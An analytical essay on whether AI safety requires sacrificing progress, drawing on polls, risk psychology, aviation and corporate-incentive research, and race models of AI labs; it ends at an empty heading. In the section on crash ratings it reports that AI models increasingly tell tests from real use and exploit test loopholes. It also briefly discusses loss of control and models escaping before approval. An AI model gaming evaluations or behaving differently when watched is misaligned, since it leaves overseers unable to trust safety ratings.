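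Several pollsters have made people choose between safety and progress in AI. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a Gallup survey that set safety rules against speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers a similar question in the 2025 Axios Harris poll. Fox News gave registered voters two different choices. Its *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports the first, from December 2025, and Balara (2026) reports the second, from May 2026, in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

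| Source and sample | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| The Daily Beast, US public | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, despite possible errors | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, 1,001 voters | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
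| Balara, 1,002 voters | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |

About 8 in 10 people chose caution whether the alternative was errors, fewer rules, less innovation or falling behind China. These alternatives are so different that many people were probably responding to the general idea of being careful. The wording does matter for some groups, however. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour the careful option, but in May they were much less likely to put protecting the public first (66 percent of under-30s did, compared with 88 percent of over-65s).

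### Approving of caution and paying for it

The pollsters didn't specify how large the sacrifice would be in any of the four questions. Nearly everyone would agree that a restaurant should use fresh ingredients even if meals cost more, but fewer would agree to pay £10 extra for dinner. We can't tell from these polls whether someone who wants AI to develop more slowly would change their mind if the pollster added that a cancer treatment would arrive three years later.

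In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose the stricter rules, and that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Because the question mentioned a particular loss, the answers are better evidence that voters would give something up for safety, though few respondents can have had a clear idea of how losing the lead would affect them.

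The fullest test is *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. It described a proposal to test AI programs before companies, banks and government agencies could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, and gave respondents arguments for and against it. Some 83 percent found it convincing that the government should not just react after harm has occurred. And 60 percent found it convincing that "being so cautious will hurt innovation" and could deprive people of many of AI's benefits, so at least 43 percent must have found both arguments convincing.

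In the end, 79 percent favoured the tests. So at least 39 percent of the whole sample found the argument about lost benefits convincing and still supported the proposal. This is modest evidence that people still support caution when reminded of its drawbacks. But the proposal covered everyday uses of AI and would not have slowed the development of frontier models.

Support for stronger measures is harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three quarters of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its questions deserve a close look. A substantial minority also seems to see a moral downside to holding back. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6 percent agreed that it would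 be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits.

Wanting both safety and progress can be coherent. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 percent wanted both this and safety rules that might slow development. The two are compatible if America's lead is large enough that it can slow down and stay ahead, or if a common rule also slows its rivals. They conflict if American companies slow down alone and the lead is only a few months.

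### Why people avoid the choice

In reality, risk and benefit often go together, because people rarely put up with something dangerous unless it does them some good. But when the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic asked participants in 1994 to rate the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies, those who thought something was very beneficial tended to think it was less risky. This pattern depended on whether they viewed it favourably overall.

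In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested a possible explanation, that people derive both judgements from a general feeling about a technology. In one experiment, the opposition between risk and benefit was stronger when participants had to give their ratings under time pressure, which left them less chance to think. In another, participants read short texts that described only the benefits or only the risks of technologies such as nuclear power, as either high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, even though the text contained no information about risk.

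If people judge AI this way, many will never notice a trade-off. An enthusiast sees large benefits and small risks, so speed seems the obvious choice, while an opponent sees the reverse. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos fits this pattern. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40 percent of Democrats but only 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. Republicans were also more likely to see a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. The poll doesn't prove that feelings produced both answers, since the two groups may trust different sources of information.

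The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied a different reason for avoiding choices. In an experiment they published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay a million dollars to save a sick boy or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he finally saved the boy. But when he had to choose which of two dying boys to save, participants thought better of him for agonising over it.

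Tetlock calls the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, and the choice between two lives a tragic one. In a taboo trade-off, even considering the price can look like a moral failing. A politician who asks how much economic growth is worth a one-point fall in the risk of extinction may therefore sound callous. But much of the choice about AI is between people who might die in a catastrophe and people who might die waiting for a cure. Voters may forgive hesitation more readily if the politician describes the choice as one between lives.

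### Politicians who promise both

Politicians have found it easier to deny that they must choose between safety and progress. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the Democratic vice-president, called the choice between protecting the public and advancing innovation a false one. In December 2025 President Trump, a Republican, signed an executive order against state AI laws. It promised a national framework under which the United States would win the AI race and children and communities would be safe. Trump has since opposed a slowdown and called warnings about AI a hoax, but he has also presented a signed agreement by tech leaders to police themselves.

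When Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, signed an AI safety law in 2025, he said that the state could protect its people while its AI industry thrived. That was a reasonable claim about this law, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and so slows them down little. But he had acknowledged a trade-off a year earlier, when he vetoed a stricter bill partly because he thought it might curtail useful innovation.

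Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that every new technology presents a dilemma between innovation and safety, and that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits as well as its harms. He wants stricter rules for AI but quicker approval for the medicines it helps to discover. Regulators typically take seven or eight years to consider a new drug, and he thinks AI could replace some of the slow experiments they require.

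Faster drug approval could cancel some of the harm from an AI slowdown. If AI discovered a drug a year later but regulators approved it in seven years instead of eight, patients would get it on the same day as before. Quicker approval without a slowdown would bring them the drug a year earlier, though, so the slowdown would still delay treatment. Removing some of the waste in the approval process saves time that society can use for either safety or faster progress.

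### How much do AI safeguards cost?

Anthropic has measured the drawbacks of one safety measure fairly precisely. Its researchers used classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into categories, to screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and to block attempts to get help with chemical weapons, for example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the system on 5,000 real conversations with Claude. The system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to produce answers.

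Those 19 refusals may matter more than the average suggests, because they probably affect chemists and biologists with legitimate questions most often. The extra computing is also expensive for a large company. If it spent $1 billion on running its models, a 23.7 percent increase would add roughly $240 million.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has since compared four versions of the system. The newest first runs a simple check on the main model's internal activity, which takes little computing, and then a more thorough one. Of the four, it was the hardest to trick and needed the least computing, and the researchers considered its refusal rate acceptable. This supports the waste claim, since the earlier system could have been safer while using less computing.

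But these measurements don't show what companies and the public would lose if development slowed. Adding a classifier is like fitting better tyres in the pizza shop example, because it protects a model that already exists and may barely delay its release. Delaying the next model by a year is more like driving slowly. The company may lose customers and its lead over rivals, and the public must wait for whatever the model would have done. Moving computing power from training to safety research has similar drawbacks.

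Classifiers make it harder for outsiders to misuse a model, but they do little to ensure that the model itself behaves well when nobody has asked it for anything dangerous. Someone who thinks the main danger is losing control of AI therefore can't conclude from a 0.38 percent rise in refusals that preventing such a loss would require little sacrifice.

### Why flying became safer as it grew

Commercial aviation has achieved both safety and progress. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that accidents and attacks killed one airline passenger worldwide for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 the rate was one for every 13.7 million, even though that period includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. This made flying about 39 times safer per boarding. Meanwhile, the number of passengers grew more than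 tenfold between the early 1970s and 2019.

Part of the reason was better technology. Jet engines were more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, which made flights safer, and they also made flights faster. Flight simulators let pilots practise emergencies without risking an aircraft. These improvements fit the quality claim, and they would probably have spread to some extent without regulation.

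Airlines also learned from disasters, including one another's. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. In 1976 the US government set up a scheme, run by NASA, through which anyone in aviation could report such mistakes confidentially. The government also required large airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

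Some of aviation's safety lessons were about people. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, after one captain began his take-off without permission. His flight engineer had doubts but did not stop him. Airlines later began training junior crew members to challenge their captains, and captains to listen.

These lessons spread because governments could enforce them. No manufacturer can sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration approves its design, so none can win customers by skipping the tests. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a dangerous type. Nick Reese, a former US official, told ABC News that people should judge AI's success as they judge an airline's, by reliable service and the absence of crashes.

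Aviation supports the claims about quality, waste and patience, but not the claim that safety requires no sacrifice. Approving a new airliner takes years, and passengers have to wait for the cheaper flights it may bring. Thousands of earlier passengers also died in the accidents the industry learned from. The industry could learn this way because even after the worst crash, everyone else was still alive to study what went wrong. The same approach would work for AI systems that make harmful mistakes in hospitals or banks, but not for one that killed everybody.

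Amodei wants a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which outside experts would test the most powerful models and the government could block the release of any that failed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research by AI that could accelerate the other three. He admits that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Unlike an airliner that has not been built, an AI model may be able to do harm before its makers submit it for approval, by escaping or helping to build a more dangerous successor.

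## When does profit reward safety?

A company that cares only about profit will still pay for some safety, because after an accident it may have to compensate victims or pay fines, and it can lose customers, staff and insurance cover. It will keep spending on safety until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar of these losses. It will ignore harm to other people that doesn't cost it money.

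### How much care a company buys

Suppose an AI company has a 5 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and expects to pay for a fifth of any harm it causes. It can lower the risk in three steps:

| Safety measure | Cost | Chance of the harm | Average saving to society | Average saving to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic testing | $0.2 billion | Falls from 5% to 3% | $4 billion | $0.8 billion |
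| Larger safety programme | $2 billion | Falls from 3% to 1% | $4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Near-perfect checks | $3 billion | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |

The company pays for basic testing, which saves it four times what it costs. The larger programme would cost $2 billion and save society $4 billion, but the company declines it because its own share of the saving is only $0.8 billion. The programme would pay for itself only if the company bore at least half of the harm. On these figures, the near-perfect checks aren't worth buying even for society as a whole, because they cost more than they save.

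Making the company legally responsible for all the harm might not be enough, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If this one is worth $50 billion, the larger programme saves it at most 2 percent of that, or $1 billion, so it would still decline the programme. It would need to be worth $100 billion before it had a financial reason to go ahead.

Even the largest companies are worth far too little to pay for the worst harms. At the $10 million per life that American officials use, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could cover only one 80,000th of that. Its executives would also die, which may matter more to them than the share price, but fear of death is a different motive from profit.

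A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose. It may also be unable to borrow money for safety measures that would pay off in the long run. So we might expect companies in financial trouble to have more accidents.

### Struggling airlines and tight targets

Airlines are a good test because they can hardly hide an accident. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's profit margin in the previous year. She allowed for differences such as flight length and Alaska's harsh conditions. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical amount of variation in her data, the accident rate was 7.4 percent lower. For an average airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

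Rose found a stronger link between profit and safety when she compared each airline with itself in more and less profitable years. This suggests that money itself made some difference, and that the link wasn't only a result of good managers being good at both making money and preventing accidents. The link was clearest among the smaller airlines. Between 1981 and 1986, an extra percentage point of profit at a small airline was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reports of less serious incidents. Among the largest airlines, profit had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines may have found it easier to raise money.

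These estimates are imprecise because accidents were rare. Rose also found no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes and competition increased. In her data, a shortage of money looks more dangerous than competition, though competition can cause the shortage.

Madsen's later study at Brigham Young University covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. This does not fully fit Rose's finding, since an airline whose profits had collapsed ought to have been more dangerous. But people who are about to hit a target have a reason to cut corners that people far from it lack. Madsen doubts that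 anyone consciously decides to reduce safety spending to reach the goal.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found a similar pattern across many American industries. Stock market analysts forecast what a company will earn, and its share price can fall sharply if it earns less. eBay's shares dropped 22 percent when it missed a forecast by one cent. Caskey and Ozel combined companies' accounts with government records of workplace injuries. In companies that met the forecast or only just beat it, employees had about 12 percent more injuries than in other companies, according to the researchers' summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

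Injuries in these companies were more common when workloads were heavier and when managers cut spending that was easy to postpone, which includes training and supervision. The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a company's compensation costs more, and in companies that depended on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. This roughly matches the simple account of the profit-seeking firm, which predicts that a company takes more care when it pays for more of the harm, even under pressure.

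Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, now has to meet investors' expectations. Its managers could be tempted to shorten a safety test that would delay a release and its revenue until the next quarter. Skipping a test may have no visible consequences for years, whereas a warehouse injury appears in a company's records fairly soon.

### When customers want the harm

Some customers prefer a less careful company. In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, but many also earn money by repairing the cars they test. Drivers whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

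*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each extra competitor within about two city blocks raised a garage's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that increase meant the garage passed roughly one in every hundred cars it should have failed.

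Bennett and colleagues had several reasons to think this was cheating. Some organisations, such as police departments and universities, run garages that test only their own vehicles and so have no customers to lose. Those garages did not become more lenient when others opened nearby. The effect also appeared mainly in cars built before 2001, whose test results mechanics could manipulate more easily. Garages in their first year, which badly needed customers, responded about four times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones.

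The people who breathed the extra exhaust were not the garages' customers, so they could not punish a lenient garage by going elsewhere. AI companies can face a similar demand for leniency. A user who is tired of a model's refusals may switch to a rival that refuses less. Most such users will have innocent reasons, but the laxer safeguards will also benefit the few who do not.

Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays them for the judgement. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. This finding is less secure than the one about garages, because Fitch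 may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway. Still, an AI company that could choose and pay its own safety inspectors would put them under much the same pressure.

Competition sometimes makes companies behave better. Jie Chen and three colleagues found that American companies facing more competition were less likely to commit misconduct, spent more on safety and had fewer injuries (*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). When large tariff cuts suddenly exposed an industry to foreign rivals, misconduct in that industry fell, which makes it more likely that competition was the cause. Companies that misbehaved did worse in the market afterwards, but only if they had strong competitors.

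This is consistent with the finding about garages. Competition lets customers leave a company whose misconduct angers them, but in New York the misconduct pleased customers. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical paper that other features of a market matter too. Even many small competitors need not tempt one another into misconduct if, for instance, each responds to newcomers by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes a strong emotional reaction. Helping someone make a biological weapon would presumably provoke such a reaction, but releasing a model two months before its safety tests are complete might not.

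### Boeing's costly mistake

Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes of its 737 MAX. US regulators certified the airliner in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane.

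At $10 million per life, the 346 deaths come to about $3.5 billion. By early 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion, over five times as much. A company that foresaw a loss that large should have been extremely careful.

In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames the failures of the Boeing 737 Max on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing was under intense pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The company expected pilots who did not know about the plane's MCAS software to cope if it malfunctioned, and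 it withheld crucial information about the software from airlines, pilots and the FAA. The FAA had let Boeing employees carry out some of the certification work.

Airbus had brought out a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul airliner first, and Boeing was trying to catch up. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training to fly it. So managers knew roughly what a delay or extra training would cost, and when Boeing would have to pay. But they apparently did not expect the crashes.

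A company can be careful enough to protect its own profits only if it knows its risks. Boeing underestimated a danger in an aircraft, even though engineers had studied aircraft for decades. AI companies have much less experience to draw on and face at least as much pressure to release models quickly. Making them pay for more of the harm they cause would help less if, like Boeing's managers, they did not believe it would happen.

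### What crash ratings changed

Customers can only reward safety they can see. The economist Savage points out that safety is arguably the most important quality an airline offers, yet airlines rarely compete over it openly. A passenger can easily compare fares and legroom, but would struggle to find out which of two large airlines maintains its engines better.

Car buyers were once in the same position. In 1997 a new European testing programme, Euro NCAP, began crash-testing popular cars and publishing star ratings. The Rover 100 received one star, and by the following year Rover had stopped making it. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so within months, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five. European law also made crash tests compulsory in these years, so the ratings were not the only reason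 cars improved. But carmakers advertised their stars, which they would hardly have done if buyers had ignored them.

Euro NCAP also rated how well each car protected pedestrians it hit. For years carmakers improved pedestrian protection much less than occupant protection. Car buyers expect to ride in the car, and they pay for the safety of the people inside it. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of a car's overall rating, so a carmaker that neglected pedestrians could no longer get the top rating.

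Published safety ratings for AI models might have similar effects, and they could cover harm to strangers from the start. But they would be harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests. Unlike a car, an AI model might behave more safely because it is being tested, in which case a high rating would mislead buyers.

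### When AI customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when profit leads companies to make AI safer. In this model, one company provides an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

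In the model, an agency's accident costs are proportional to *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the amount of safety training, *b* is how much accidents hurt the agency, and β is how quickly training prevents them. The agency adds training until the next bit would cost more than it saves. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the accident costs, and the best amount of training rises with the square root of *b*, so an agency that suffers four times as much from each accident will do twice as much training.

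Competition generally leads the agencies to do more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. For example, Tsoy's formulas can be applied to five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, with β equal to 1. If the agencies do their own training, each ends up with a chatbot that has had about 50 percent more safety training than if the five had acted as one company.

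The provider has weaker incentives because, in the main version of the model, it does not pay for accidents and gains from a safer product only through the higher fee the agencies will pay. Bargaining over that fee leaves some of the benefit with the agencies, so the provider may do too little safety training even from the industry's point of view. The agencies would pay it to do more if they acted together, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy also finds that stronger competition can reduce total safety training by leaving the agencies with less profit, which may be what happened to Rose's small airlines.

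These results give some support to the idea that markets reward AI safety, but they depend on assumptions that suit travel agencies better than frontier AI. They assume that the firms using the AI suffer when it fails, and that extra safety training doesn't make the product less useful. The main model has only one provider, so it cannot describe a race between companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

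### Which harms do customers notice?

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider damage to society. Customers have good reason to complain about ordinary malfunctions, but much less reason to complain about most of the others:

| Harm | Who suffers | Does the customer have a reason to demand better? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives a firm's clients bad advice | The firm and its clients | Yes, as soon as the clients complain |
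| A criminal uses the AI for fraud or a cyberattack | The victims | Not the criminal, who is the customer |
| The AI helps someone make a biological weapon | Possibly millions of strangers | Not the person making it, and other customers may never know of the risk |
| Employers replace staff with AI | The workers | Usually not, since the employer saves their wages |
| People lose control of an AI system | Potentially everyone | Yes, but the harm may come too late for complaints |

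The profit motive still gives strangers some protection. If investigators traced an attack to a particular model, its maker could lose customers who had nothing to do with the attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies probably acted partly from conscience and partly from fear of scandal. But Bengio and colleagues also note that misuse can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption. Careful companies would share that loss with the careless one that caused it, so the careless company would again pay for only part of the damage.

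### The Race to the Top

In Amodei's "Race to the Top", the pressure on rivals comes mainly from recruits who tell them why they chose Anthropic, though he says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it works without anyone organising it. He says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

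Employees can press a company to protect strangers in ways that customers usually can't. A researcher at an AI company may know that it shortened a test, and may care about people who will never buy its product. In the pizza town, a driver might refuse to work for the shop that tells him to speed, even though its customers are happy. If enough good drivers refuse, speeding becomes expensive for the owner.

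In the example at the start of this section, the company would lose $1.2 billion by adopting the larger safety programme. If its reputation for caution also attracted researchers and customers who brought in more than $1.2 billion in profit, it would adopt the programme without being required to by law and without losing money. A company with tens of billions in revenue could conceivably gain that much. Making up the loss becomes much harder when caution means delaying a new model for a year, because the company might lose far more in sales than it could gain from recruits.

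The Race to the Top also requires researchers to judge a company's practices correctly before they join, and to turn down a careless employer that offers better pay. Many of them own shares in their employer, so they also profit from speed. Rivals have to adopt the safety practices themselves, but a company that wants to stop losing recruits may find it cheaper to publish an impressive safety policy than to follow one.

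Amodei has hired thousands of people and is well placed to see why they come, but his evidence is his own account, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. He gives no figures for how often those rivals changed a practice or what it cost them. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive companies to lower their standards, and that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, whose position speeds up the whole field.

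## Why do competing companies move faster than they would together choose?

A company can value caution and still hurry, because a rival that arrives first may take most of the reward. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The teams also mind losing to one another, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At the highest level of enmity in the model, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

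Suppose two teams feel that much enmity, neither knows how skilled anyone is, and skill varies only as much as care does. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is slightly more likely to win, but its AI is more dangerous if it wins. These effects balance when both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, both would choose complete safety.

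The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. If skill varies twice as much as care, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, take every precaution. The formulas give a 33 percent chance of disaster when each team knows only its own skill, and 42 percent when everyone's skill is public. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cannot take many precautions without losing the lead.

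But each team in this model decides only once, so it cannot respond to what the others do. It also cannot choose to build the same AI later, which is what most people who ask for restraint want.

### Three labs and a prize

In the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three AI companies, or labs, choose how fast to develop AI. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab devotes 5 percent of it to safety research, decides what share goes to making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

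If the labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, the race takes 18 months. Halving that share adds only about four months, because a slower lab has more computers by the time it reaches each stage.

Labs that get through this period without a catastrophe all have a valuable business, and one of them also wins commercial leadership, which Gan assumes makes up half of the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of becoming the leader, compared with one in three if all three arrive together.

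The danger in Gan's model is that people lose control of AI. This risk grows as AI systems become more capable and as labs develop them faster, and it shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them. Delay gives researchers time to learn, but it also means more time exposed to dangerous systems. If researchers learned nothing about safety in that time, delay would only add to the danger, and no lab in the model would want to slow down. Gan's results therefore depend on the delay premise, that slower development makes AI safer.

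### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a lab to accept the delay. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which nearly equals the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small.

Suppose three labs are evenly matched and one arrives a month late. Waiting for its money reduces that lab's expected value by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by one twentieth, from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. Because the prize accounts for half of what the lab expects to earn, the lower chance reduces its expected value by another 2.5 percent. For the delay to be worthwhile, its benefit to the lab must therefore be at least 2.75 percent of the lab's expected value.

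When this lab slows down, however, it makes all three labs safer and gets only a third of the total benefit. The total benefit must be three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before the lab will wait. This is the full sum:

| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Reduction in hazard needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|
| The lab is impatient | 0.25% |
| Some of the safety benefit goes to the other two labs | 0.50% |
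| The lab is less likely to win the prize | 7.5% |
| **Total for a racing lab** | **about 8.3%** |
| **Total under a common rule** | **0.25%** |

If a common rule delays all three labs by a month, none loses ground to the others. The only drawback left is the wait, which the labs weigh against the benefit to all three. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the three labs would if they decided together.

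Gan gets the 7.5 percent for the contest by assuming that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then calculating how much the prize must matter to make them do so. If his other assumptions are right, impatience and indifference to rivals' safety are far too weak to explain such a fast race. But he has no separate evidence of how much a month's lead is worth to a real company.

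### What the labs would choose together

The racing labs finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6 percent. Gan also calculates what happens under several other conditions:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
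| Three labs race, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in this table maximizes the labs' own joint profits. If the companies believed these figures, they would want to stop nearly all capability research out of self-interest alone, as long as their rivals had to stop too. It is hard to imagine any government enforcing a limit of 0.06 percent for almost six years. A year's delay is more realistic, but it leaves nearly half the danger in place.

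More labs make the race faster because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and gets a smaller share of the safety benefit when it slows down. Gan assumes here that dividing the industry among more labs doesn't alone make AI more dangerous. If each extra lab brings its own danger, the labs may spend less on research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Slowing the race therefore conflicts with preventing a few companies from dominating AI, the outcome that critics of a slowdown fear.

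### When one lab slows down alone

In Gan's main case, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent without waiting for a rule, its rivals slow down too, from 50 to 35 percent. Each rival now has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose from a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller compared with the labs' ordinary business, though, a little restraint by one lab would make the others speed up, as is commonly feared.

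The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. This is a large gain in safety, but by Gan's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty. A company that did this would be giving up on leading the industry.

A short delay reduces a lab's chance of the prize much less. If one of three evenly matched labs arrived six weeks after the other two, its chance would fall only from 33 to 31 percent. The delay would also lower the overall chance of catastrophe by roughly one percentage point, if the danger is as great as in Gan's main case. Anthropic's six-week training delay could therefore have been worthwhile even if no other lab did the same, although it would have left almost all of the danger in place.

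The labs in this model can't keep a voluntary agreement to go slowly. Once all three have slowed down, each can improve its chance of winning the prize by speeding up again, and an extra month of caution at that point adds too little safety to outweigh that gain.

### More safety research, or no secrets

Instead of limiting speed, a government could require labs to do more safety research. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further, but the labs would respond by racing faster. They would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power and leave none for customers. If the labs also had to follow a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

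Better safety methods have a similar effect. If labs learned 25 percent more from each month of safety research, the risk at the original speed would be 63 percent, but the labs would speed up and bring it back to 66 percent. In the same way, the owner of the pizza shop with automatic brakes tells the drivers to go faster. Gan probably exaggerates the response to higher safety spending, because his model leaves out the revenue a real lab would lose by taking computing power away from customers.

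His most surprising result is that labs would slow down if they published every advance in capability immediately. They would all have the same technology, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring more advanced AI, and its dangers, closer for all of them equally. A lab would then have no private reason to hurry, and the three would slow to the pace of the common rule.

This can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Teams in Armstrong's model learn how skilled their rivals are, whereas teams in Gan's receive their rivals' discoveries. A lab that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but that reason disappears if the rival already has everything the lab has.

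For this to work, labs would have to publish everything immediately. A lab that kept its best ideas secret for three months would have a three-month lead. Foreign rivals would get the discoveries too, as Gan points out. He counts only the danger of losing control of AI and leaves out the danger that criminals could use what the labs published.

### How far to trust these numbers

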